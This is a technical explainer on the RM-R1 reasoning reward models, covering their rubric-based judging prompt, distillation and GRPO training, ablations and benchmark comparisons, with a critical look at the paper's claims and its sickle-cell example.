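# RM-R1: reward models that write rubrics before judging

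## What RM-R1 is and how it judges two answers

RM-R1 is a family of six open reward models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. The older kind outputs only a number. An RM-R1 model receives a prompt and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning, and then names the better answer. For conversational questions, the reasoning should include a rubric, a list of weighted grading criteria that the model writes for that question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RM-R1* that such reasoning makes a reward model more accurate and lets people see why it prefers one answer.

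### Reward models and the pairs they learn from

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage in training a language model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model grades them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. A reward model is used because people can't grade as many answers as training requires, but the reward model's mistakes also shape the policy. Reward models are also used to pick the best of several answers from a finished model and to filter machine-written training data, as described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

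Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x*, two answers *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ, and a label *l* identifying the better answer. According to the first version of *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers collect comparisons instead of numerical scores because people score inconsistently, while picking the better of two answers is easier and gives more consistent data.

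To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in a layer that produces one number *r* for each answer. A standard training loss for it, the Bradley–Terry loss, is

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋) )

where *y*₊ is the preferred answer, *y*₋ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the score of the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores counts, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Models of this type are cheap to run and often accurate, but they give no reasons.

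A generative reward model keeps the original output layer and writes its judgment as text, and a program then extracts the verdict. In the simplest version, a developer asks an ordinary chat model which of two answers is better, without any extra training. The text makes the judgment easier to follow but takes more computing time. Chen and colleagues complain that the reasoning in such judgments is often superficial and does little to improve accuracy.

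Their remedy is what they call a reasoning reward model, a generative reward model trained to reason at length before its verdict. The formal setup is the same as for other generative reward models. The model produces a text *j* token by token, given *x*, *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ, and the text contains a predicted label that should match *l* as often as possible. Reasoning reward models differ in how much they reason first and in whether training has targeted that reasoning, so the boundary is one of degree. Chen and colleagues also count several earlier systems as reasoning reward models.

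RM-R1 models are pairwise reward models, which only pick the better of two answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish these from pointwise models, which give each answer its own score. Ranking more than two answers with RM-R1 therefore requires repeated comparisons. Training a policy with it requires turning its verdicts into numbers, for instance by counting how many comparisons each answer wins.

### Origins and release

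Reward models that write before they judge predate RM-R1. In Generative Verifiers, Lunjun Zhang and colleagues treated reward modelling as next-token prediction. Their model reasons through a mathematical answer step by step, and the probability it then gives to a word such as "Yes" or "No" serves as the reward. Liu and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, came closer to rubrics with DeepSeek-GRM. They describe training that encourages the model to write principles suited to the question before it writes a critique. JudgeLRM applied reasoning models to judging answers. Chen and colleagues name DeepSeek-GRM and JudgeLRM as the work closest to RM-R1, and claim that their contribution is a systematic comparison of ways to train such a model.

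The training approach and the "R1" in the name point to DeepSeek-R1, which the team credits as the inspiration for the concept on its GitHub account, RM-R1-UIUC. DeepSeek trained that reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a simple rule can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RM-R1 applies the same method to preference judgments, where the rule checks whether the verdict matches the label.

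The paper has twelve authors, nine from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and one each from the University of California, San Diego, Texas A&M University and Stevens Institute of Technology. They released RM-R1 in May 2025 and presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The six checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) form two groups, each with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The Instruct checkpoints start from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a series of general chat models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The DeepSeek-distilled checkpoints start from Qwen models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The team put the models and datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face. Its code covers both training stages, evaluation on public benchmarks, tools for generating training data, and a demonstration notebook.

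### The three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues test RM-R1 on three public collections of prompts and answers in which one answer is known to be better. RewardBench, one of the first benchmarks for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors of content and avoids favoring an answer for its more impressive style. It covers chat, safety, mathematics and code at three difficulty levels, and requires the most reasoning of the three benchmarks. RMB is the broadest, with more than 25,000 test cases in 49 real-world scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness. It has a pairwise format and a best-of-N format, in which the reward model must find the best of several answers.

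Random guessing picks the better answer in a pair 50% of the time, so a reward model with 70% accuracy is only 20 points better than chance. Guessing scores lower in the best-of-N format because there are more answers to choose from. The overall RMB score averages the two formats, so guessing would score somewhat below 50% on it.

### The judging prompt

RM-R1's defining procedure is the chain-of-rubrics. For the Instruct checkpoints, this procedure is in a fixed system prompt, which the model reads before the material to be judged. The prompt assigns the model the role of an impartial judge of two chatbots that have answered a client's question.

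The model must first label the task as Reasoning or Chat. Reasoning covers mathematics, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge, logical deduction or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, stylistic rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help. Chen and colleagues separate the two because they need different standards. For example, a written criterion can capture politeness, but a mathematical answer must be judged on whether it is correct. The definitions overlap, though. A medical question could fit either label because it requires domain knowledge and is also factual conversation.

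If the label is Chat, the model writes evaluation criteria specific to the question, weights them by importance, and briefly justifies the criteria and weights. It then compares the two answers against this rubric, quoting or paraphrasing each inside marked tags. It ends with a verdict of A or B, and the prompt does not allow a tie.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this branch with a user who feels not good enough for their job, keeps making mistakes and wonders about quitting. One answer offers sympathy and suggests talking to a mentor. The other is well written but says the job may not be right for them and that "not everyone is cut out for everything". The rubric lists empathy, psychological safety, constructive guidance and building the user's self-confidence, and the first answer wins on those criteria. An ordinary instruct model, without the long reasoning, picks the second.

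If the label is Reasoning, the model solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric. It puts its final answer between solution tags, then uses that solution to evaluate both chatbots' answers for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. It quotes or paraphrases the answers as in the Chat branch and gives the same kind of verdict. In their conference slides, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the model's solution as the rubric for these tasks. How well this works depends on how well the model can solve the problem. If its solution is wrong, it compares both answers with that wrong solution, and the prompt includes no step for checking the solution first.

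The prompt that Chen and colleagues first published ended with instructions to judge only the content of the answers and to ignore their order, their length and the names of the chatbots. The conference version of the paper prints the prompt without these instructions.

The DeepSeek-distilled checkpoints use a much shorter prompt. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, evaluate the quality of the two answers, and finish with A or B in a set format. It has no classification step, no instruction to solve the problem first, and no mention of rubrics, although the paper prints it under the heading "Chain-of-Rubrics". Chen and colleagues explain that these models have no system prompt, so the instructions go into the user's message, but this doesn't explain why the instructions are so brief. These checkpoints still reason before they answer because their earlier training taught them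 to. But a user who wants an explicit weighted rubric with every judgment is better served by an Instruct checkpoint, because only the Instruct prompt requires one.

### A worked example: the symptoms of sickle-cell disease

Chen and colleagues print one judgment in full, from a model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The question is "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven items. Answer B explains that the disease is a genetic disorder of the red blood cells, describes seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and advises the reader to consult a healthcare provider.

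For comparison, they give the same pair to a cold-start model, which went through reinforcement learning without first being trained on reasoning by stronger models. Both models label the task Chat. The cold-start model writes a rubric of relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), with no criterion for whether the listed symptoms are true. It rates A as relevant, wide-ranging and well organised, describes B's explanation of the disease as possibly unnecessary, and prefers A.

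RM-R1's rubric puts accuracy first (40%), followed by comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). The stated reason for this order is that correct information is crucial for medical conditions. Under accuracy, RM-R1 labels two of A's items, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", as "not typical of sickle-cell disease", and rates B more accurate. It also rates B higher on the other three criteria and chooses B, which Chen and colleagues mark as correct.

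RM-R1 assigns percentage weights to its criteria but never calculates a score from them. It gives neither answer points for accuracy or clarity, so there is nothing to multiply by 40% or 20%, and the prompt includes no step for adding up points. The weights show which criteria the model prioritized. We can't tell from this example whether they influenced the verdict, because B wins on every criterion and would win with any weights.

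The paper presents this judgment as a success, saying RM-R1 "correctly identifies inaccuracies" in answer A, but medical references do not support that claim about vision loss. Mayo Clinic lists vision problems as a symptom of sickle cell anemia, one form of the disease, and blindness as a complication. Sickled cells can plug the tiny vessels that supply the eye and damage the retina. According to the US CDC's *Complications of SCD* (2024), a person with such a blockage may notice nothing at first, then suddenly have trouble seeing, and end up permanently blind.

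The skin lesions are harder to judge. A's wording is odd, and neither Mayo Clinic's symptom list nor *Sickle Cell Disease Symptoms*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), includes anything like it. But in a literature review, *Leg ulcers in sickle cell disease patients*, Granja, Quintão and colleagues (2020) call leg ulcers the most common skin complication of the disease and describe them as painful and sometimes covered with yellowish dead tissue. The share of patients with leg ulcers ranges from 1% in Saudi Arabia to 75% in Jamaica, so how typical they are depends a good deal on the country.

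Answer B also contains a weak claim that RM-R1 does not flag. It says that the disease can cause dark areas of pigmentation, "particularly on the hands and feet". Neither symptom list mentions this. Granja and colleagues do report darker or lighter skin around the ulcers, but those usually form near the ankles. The confusion may come from hydroxyurea, a drug that doctors widely prescribe for sickle-cell disease. *Melanonychia and skin hyperpigmentation with hydroxyurea therapy* (Koley, Choudhary and Salodkar, 2010) describes a leukaemia patient whose hands, legs and fingernails darkened while he was taking it. If so, B presents a side effect of treatment as a symptom of the disease.

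The table sets the items on which the two answers differ most against the symptom lists of Mayo Clinic and NHLBI.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B | In the two symptom lists | Objection from RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of pain | No | Yes | Both | None |
| Swelling of hands and feet | Yes | No | Both | None |
| Jaundice | Yes | No | One | None |
| Vision loss | Yes | No | One | "Not typical" |
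| Painful red or yellow skin lesions | Yes | No | Neither | "Not typical" |
| Dark pigmentation of hands and feet | No | Yes | Neither | None |

The best factual argument for answer B is in the first row. Mayo Clinic calls attacks of extreme pain a major symptom of the disease, while answer A lists eleven items but mentions pain only in connection with skin lesions. RM-R1's verdict is defensible, but largely for this reason, which its evaluation does not mention.

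When RM-R1 calls vision loss "not typical", it probably means that listing it is inaccurate, not just that other signs are more common. Under comprehensiveness, it describes several of A's items as "inaccurate or uncommon", and under helpfulness it marks A down "due to inaccuracies". Its mistake under accuracy therefore also affects these two criteria, and the three together make up 80% of the weight.

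Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that misses an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback is fluent. The rubric here is sound. Accuracy belongs at the top for a medical question, and the cold-start model went wrong by leaving it out. RM-R1 failed because it applied the accuracy criterion using a false belief, and weighting accuracy more heavily would only have given that belief more influence. The Reasoning branch might not have helped either, because the model would have first written its own list of symptoms from the same knowledge.

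RM-R1 states its objection in words, so a reader can check it and find the mistake, which a scalar score would have hidden. This only helps if someone reads the judgment. Policy training uses only the verdict, and here the verdict favours an answer that lists dark pigmentation and leaves out vision loss.

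## How RM-R1 was trained and what each step adds

The team trained RM-R1 on about 72,000 preference pairs. The three Instruct checkpoints first went through distillation, in which they imitated judgments by stronger models. They then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which they wrote their own judgments and a simple rule checked the verdicts. The three DeepSeek-distilled checkpoints started with RLVR because they had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

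### The preference pairs

About three quarters of the pairs come from the Skywork collection. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected and filtered open preference data down to 80,000 pairs, far fewer than other collections contain. One of the scalar reward models they trained on these pairs then led the RewardBench ranking. Chen and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection. Version 0.1 shared some prompts with RewardBench, so a model trained on it would have already seen some of the test prompts. They added 8,000 pairs of programming answers from Code-Preference-Pairs and all of Math-DPO-10K, which has roughly 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions.

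The team also removed the magpie_ultra subset, about 30% of Skywork. Its rejected answers contained a special token, of the kind that opens a turn in a chat transcript, and its preferred answers did not. A model could have learned to pick the preferred answer by checking for the token instead of evaluating the content.

### Distillation from Claude and o3

Chen and colleagues expected an ordinary chat model to judge inconsistently without training on good examples. To produce the examples, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge about 8,700 pairs, 12% of the data, using RM-R1's prompt. Claude reached the wrong verdict on about 25% of them, mostly harder chat questions. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each failed trace (the written reasoning with its verdict), the original prompt and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a corrected trace.

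Chen and colleagues chose this order after reading samples from both models. Claude's samples were good on easier tasks and took safety into account. Those from o3 were better on hard questions about helpfulness but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

o3 therefore wrote roughly 2,200 of the traces after being shown which answer was labeled better. These traces are concentrated on hard chat questions, where people are most likely to disagree about the label. If a label was wrong, o3 argued for the worse answer, and RM-R1 was trained on that argument.

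Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the traces:

*L*(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log *r*θ( *yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ₋₁* )

Here *x* is the input, *y* is a trace followed by the correct label, *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of *y*, and *r*θ is the model with weights θ. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the stronger model wrote. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the trace.

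The formula gives every token the same weight. The verdict is only a few tokens at the end of a trace that can run to hundreds, so getting it right has little effect on the loss. At this stage, the model therefore mostly learns to write like Claude and o3.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage only the verdict earns a reward. Chen and colleagues added this stage because distilled models often overfit to patterns in the traces and generalize poorly. They treat the reward model as if it were the policy. It writes a judgment *j*, receives a reward *R*, and training maximizes

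E[ *R*(*x*, *j*) ] − β · KL( *r*θ ‖ *r*ref )

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model *r*ref, the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training could replace readable reasoning with any text that happened to earn reward.

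The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. Adding a bonus for following the required format made no significant difference in accuracy, since the distilled models already formatted their judgments properly.

The optimization method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, uses a value function to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO instead samples several judgments of the same pair and compares each with the group's average. RM-R1 writes seven judgments per pair, and each receives an advantage:

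*Aᵢ* = ( *Rᵢ* − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

If five of the seven verdicts are right and two are wrong, the rewards add up to 3, so the mean is 3/7, or 0.43, and the population standard deviation is 0.90. Each correct judgment then gets an advantage of about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct judgments more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Each wrong judgment has a larger effect because errors were rarer. Training adjusts the whole judgment this way, including the rubric and the quotations.

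If all seven verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and the pair provides no signal, whether the model was always right or always wrong. So the model learns only from pairs where its verdict varies between attempts. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1.

In this stage, the Instruct checkpoints trained on the roughly 64,000 pairs left over from distillation, and the DeepSeek-distilled checkpoints trained on the full set. Judgments could be up to 8,192 tokens long. Training used one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors for the 7-billion-parameter models, two such machines for the 14-billion models and four for the 32-billion models.

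### What each step adds on RewardBench

Chen and colleagues measured the steps on the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Cold-start RL | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Cold-start RL, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
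| Cold-start RL, rubrics, task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| RM-R1 (the same, after distillation) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

In the second row, the model gets a plain instruction to compare the answers, explain its evaluation and give a verdict. Reinforcement learning with that prompt, the recipe copied from mathematics, adds 3.7 of the 5.6 points between the untrained model and RM-R1, or about two thirds of the improvement. Rubrics add 0.6, task classification 0.7 and distillation 0.6. The team nevertheless concludes that copying the mathematics recipe is "insufficient for training strong reasoning reward models".

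The conclusion had better support in the first version of the paper, where Chen and colleagues reported 89.8 for cold-start RL with task classification and 92.9 for the full recipe, a 3.1-point benefit from distillation. But the four category scores behind the 92.9 figure have an average of only 91.4, which is the figure in the later table. That table also gives a higher score for the cold-start model. These two changes reduced the benefit to 0.6 points, but the wording of the conclusion stayed the same.

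Rubrics raise the scores for chat, hard chat and safety by 0.5 to 1.1 points and leave the reasoning score almost unchanged. With task classification, the model solves reasoning problems itself before judging, and its reasoning score rises by 2.1 points.

Chen and colleagues also write that distillation improves performance "across all axes", but the reasoning score falls from 96.3 to 95.2 when distillation is added. Hard chat gains 0.5 points and safety gains 0.3. Only ordinary chat improves much, by 3.0 points, and without that category the average would fall slightly. Chat is the smallest category, with 358 prompts, so 3.0 points is about 11 prompts. Even with this gain, RM-R1 scores below the untrained model on chat, so distillation mostly recovers chat performance lost during cold-start RL.

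The last step in the table also changes the reward. The cold-start models earned one point for a correct verdict and another for correct formatting, while RM-R1 was rewarded for the verdict alone. This probably matters little, because once all seven judgments of a pair follow the format, they earn the same formatting point, which GRPO subtracts out. The lack of repeated runs is a bigger problem, since differences of half a point in the table could come from chance.

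Distillation may still add more than 0.6 points in other settings, since the comparison covers only the largest model on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues introduced distillation because weaker models often fail to discover good rubrics by reinforcement learning alone, so it should help the 7-billion-parameter model most. However, they did not publish the same breakdown for that size.

Distillation without reinforcement learning takes the 32-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 89.0, a gain of 3.2 points. Distillation and reinforcement learning improve much of the same skill, so whichever comes second appears to add less.

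### Training on answers alone

A cheaper alternative is to train the model to output the verdict immediately, with no reasoning. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the labels. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method on all three benchmarks:

| Training data | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Answers only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| All pairs | Distillation, then answers only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
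| All pairs | RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| About 9,000 pairs | Answers only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| About 9,000 pairs | Distillation only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

With all the data, RM-R1 outperforms answer-only training by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The RewardBench gain alone would barely justify the extra computation for reasoning. The gap is largest on RMB, the broadest benchmark, rather than on the reasoning-heavy RM-Bench, which suggests that reasoning mainly improves performance on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

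The rows with 9,000 pairs give the cleanest evidence that reasoning helps. Both models learned by imitation from the same pairs, but the one that also had reasoning traces to imitate scored higher by 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. The traces also carried knowledge from Claude and o3, so part of the gain may come from those stronger models rather than from reasoning itself.

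Answer-only training can also undo the gains from distillation. The distilled model scores 72.0 on RMB, but further training on answers alone lowers its score to 65.4, slightly below that of the model trained without any reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning after distillation instead raises the score to 73.0. A developer who wants to add more labeled pairs to a distilled judge should therefore avoid training it on the labels alone.

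Chen and colleagues call the comparison fair because the methods use the same amount of data, but the amount of computing differs. Reinforcement learning requires seven written judgments per pair, and the finished model also takes more computing to run.

### Model size, token budget and stability

Larger models gained more from the training. Chen and colleagues compared the average scores of Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the three benchmarks before and after training. The relative improvement grew roughly linearly with size, even though larger models start from higher scores and have less room to improve. The team says the results "strongly support a scaling law" and extends the line to 3 and 72 billion parameters, but it has only three measured points and trained no model at either projected size.

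The team also trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model with output limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, then tested each version with the limit used in its training. Accuracy rose with the limit. Because the training and testing limits changed together, these results are weak evidence of how a released checkpoint would perform if a user lowered its limit. A model trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens might run out of space before it reaches a verdict, and do worse than one trained with the lower limit.

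Reinforcement learning was less stable from a cold start than after distillation. In the 14-billion-parameter Instruct model, cold-start judgments grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop. Because the cold-start reward included the formatting point, the drop could also reflect broken formatting as well as wrong verdicts. The distilled model wrote longer judgments from the start, shortened them, and then gradually lengthened them again, while its reward rose smoothly. The team shows one run of each kind. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also focused on stability in *R1-Reward*, where they used reinforcement learning to train a reward model for multimodal systems.

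### The argument that reinforcement learning resists shortcuts

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for following imitation with reinforcement learning. It concerns shortcuts, which are features that usually indicate the right answer but don't make it right, such as the token in magpie_ultra. The argument compares a robust feature, which always gives the correct label, with a trivial feature, which sometimes disagrees with the robust one. A model that follows the trivial feature is wrong exactly when the two disagree.

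The argument begins with a lemma about how often these disagreements appear in the training data. It makes three assumptions:

- Developers build the imitation data by sampling from the full range of cases and keeping only those with a high reward.
- This filter keeps some cases and discards others.
- Disagreements are more common among the discarded cases than among the kept ones.

It follows that disagreements are rarer in the imitation data than in the full range. Let α be the share of cases that the filter keeps, ε the rate of disagreement among them, and *d* the rate among the discarded ones. The overall rate is

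δ = αε + (1 − α)*d*

and therefore δ − ε = (1 − α)(*d* − ε), which is positive whenever *d* is greater than ε. If the filter keeps 75% of cases, with disagreements in 2% of the kept cases and 20% of the discarded ones, the overall rate is 6.5%. Imitation then sees the shortcut fail in 2% of cases, and reinforcement learning, which the argument assumes to cover the full range, in 6.5%.

Chen and colleagues then compare the incentives in a proposition. Switching from the shortcut to the robust feature lowers the error rate by ε under imitation and raises the expected reward by δ under reinforcement learning. Since δ is larger, reinforcement learning gives the model a stronger incentive to drop the shortcut. They add that a small imitation dataset may contain no examples where the two features disagree. For *N* independent examples, the probability of that is (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 8,700 traces, it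 is about 42% if the shortcut fails once in 10,000 cases, but only about 0.02% if it fails once in 1,000. The point therefore applies only to shortcuts that almost never fail.

The mathematics is correct, but reinforcement learning's advantage comes entirely from the assumption about data. In the proposition, both methods are scored by how often the model's answer matches the true label, and they differ only in which cases they are scored on. If imitation had the full range of cases, its incentive would also be δ, and if reinforcement learning had only the filtered ones, its incentive would fall to ε. The robust feature is also the best choice under imitation whenever ε is above zero. The proposition therefore supports training on broader data, by either method.

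The assumption also fits RM-R1 poorly. The team kept the quarter of pairs on which Claude failed and had o3 rewrite the traces. A filter would have discarded these hard chat questions, where a shortcut seems most likely to fail. Both training stages drew on the same collection of preference pairs, so unless the 8,700 pairs were unusually easy, shortcuts should fail about as often in them as in the rest, which makes ε roughly equal to δ.

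The assumption looks more plausible if a "case" means a written judgment instead of a preference pair, which the lemma allows. After the repairs, every trace that RM-R1 imitated ended in the right verdict. During reinforcement learning, the model also wrote judgments with wrong verdicts and was penalized for them. This difference between the methods could help a model unlearn bad habits. The proposition doesn't capture this effect because it treats a model as a fixed rule that assigns one answer to each case and leaves out how the model learns from its own attempts.

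Chen and colleagues say nearly the opposite of the appendix when they discuss their results. They report that reinforcement learning alone often makes a model focus on superficial features, which the sickle-cell example was meant to show, and they present distillation as the fix. The two claims are compatible if reinforcement learning can only strengthen good reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. Distillation would then supply the reasoning and reinforcement learning would select for it, which is a more plausible account of the training method than the appendix's proposition.

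RM-R1 was trained on about seven times as many pairs in reinforcement learning as in distillation, so its improvement in the second stage may partly reflect more data. The answer-only comparison used all the pairs but left out the reasoning. Training a model to imitate written reasoning traces for all 72,000 pairs could separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of more data. If RM-R1 still outperformed that model, it would be evidence that reinforcement learning itself helped. Chen and colleagues did not test such a model.

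## What RM-R1 scores, and which checkpoint does best

The DeepSeek-distilled model with 32 billion parameters has the highest average of the six checkpoints, 81.5% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The Instruct model of the same size averages 81.2%. The table compares the family with three of the strongest rivals that Chen and colleagues included. Two are scalar models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has the highest average of the earlier reward models, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is the largest. The third is GPT-4o, a general chat model from OpenAI used as a judge.

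| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 Instruct 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 Instruct 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-distilled 14B | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| RM-R1 Instruct 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
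| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

Chen and colleagues ran the competing models themselves where the weights and prompts were public, and otherwise copied scores from technical reports and leaderboards. In the GPT-4o row, the RMB score comes from the May 2024 version and the other two scores from the August 2024 version, according to their detailed tables.

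### Where the lead comes from

The best RM-R1 checkpoint leads INF-ORM by 2.7 points on average, with less than half the parameters. The whole lead comes from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 is 13.0 points ahead. INF-ORM scores higher on the other two benchmarks, by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RMB. Most of the RewardBench gap is in hard chat, where INF-ORM scores 91.0 and RM-R1 80.3.

The next table breaks down the RM-Bench scores, first by difficulty and then by subject.

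| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| Instruct 14B | 82.6 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 14B | 86.2 | 83.6 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 |
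| Instruct 32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 32B | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

Half of the best checkpoint's lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench comes from mathematics, and another third comes from code. The two models score almost the same on safety.

RM-Bench's difficulty levels depend on style. Each correct answer and each wrong answer comes in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. A comparison is easy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, hard when the wrong answer does, and normal when the styles match.

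INF-ORM scores 44.8 on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so it often gives the response with a mistake the higher score because of its impressive style. RM-R1 scores 76.7 on them but is slightly behind INF-ORM on the easy ones. The normal comparisons best measure whether a model detects the mistake itself, because style favors neither response. RM-R1 leads by 9.3 points on those and by 31.9 on the hard ones, so much of its advantage on RM-Bench comes from resistance to style.

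The size of the lead also depends on which score is used for INF-ORM. The RM-R1 paper reports 70.9 on RM-Bench, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.8 and *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.4. With the two higher scores, the best checkpoint's lead in the three-benchmark average shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.7 or 1.2. The 14B DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint, which the RM-R1 paper ranks above all earlier reward models, would fall slightly behind INF-ORM.

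### Which checkpoint to use

At 7 billion parameters, the Instruct checkpoint is the better choice for almost everything except mathematics. It averages 4.7 points more than the DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint, whose RMB score of 55.1 is not far above guessing. The distilled checkpoint probably scores lower because DeepSeek built its 7B version on Qwen2.5-Math, a math model, but used general Qwen2.5 models for the 14B and 32B versions.

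At 14 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-distilled checkpoint leads by 1.8 points on average. It also beats the 32B Instruct model on RM-Bench, so it suits someone who needs a judge for mathematics or code and has limited hardware.

At 32 billion parameters, the averages differ by only 0.3 points, which is too little to show which model is better. With the uncorrected RewardBench score of 92.9 from the paper's first version, the Instruct model would average 81.7 and rank first.

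The choice of model at this size should depend on the task. On RM-Bench, the DeepSeek-distilled model leads by 11.6 points in mathematics and 7.3 in code. The Instruct model leads by 3.2 points on RMB, mostly because it judges harmlessness better. It finds the most harmless of several answers 68.2% of the time, against 61.8% for the DeepSeek-distilled model, while their helpfulness scores differ by less than two points. The Instruct model also leads by 2.8 points on RewardBench's hard chat questions.

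The Instruct model is therefore the better judge for a general chat assistant, and its prompt also requires a written rubric for chat questions. But the evidence on safety is mixed, because the DeepSeek-distilled model leads by 1.5 points on RM-Bench's safety questions.

Chen and colleagues used 8,700 examples to distill the Instruct checkpoints, while DeepSeek used 800,000 to train the models that the other half of the family starts from. This difference matters to someone training a similar model mainly if their starting model has no ready-made reasoning version.

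### How the headline claim changed

The first version of the paper claimed that RM-R1 outperformed larger models by "up to 13.8%", but later versions say "up to 4.9%". Both figures seem to come from the scores in the tables, though this is an inference.

The 13.8 is probably a gap in percentage points on RM-Bench, where the best checkpoint scores 83.9 and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 70.1. The paper's first version left GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro out of the comparison. Gemini scores 75.2, so including it reduces the lead to 8.7 points, the figure Chen and colleagues now give for RM-Bench.

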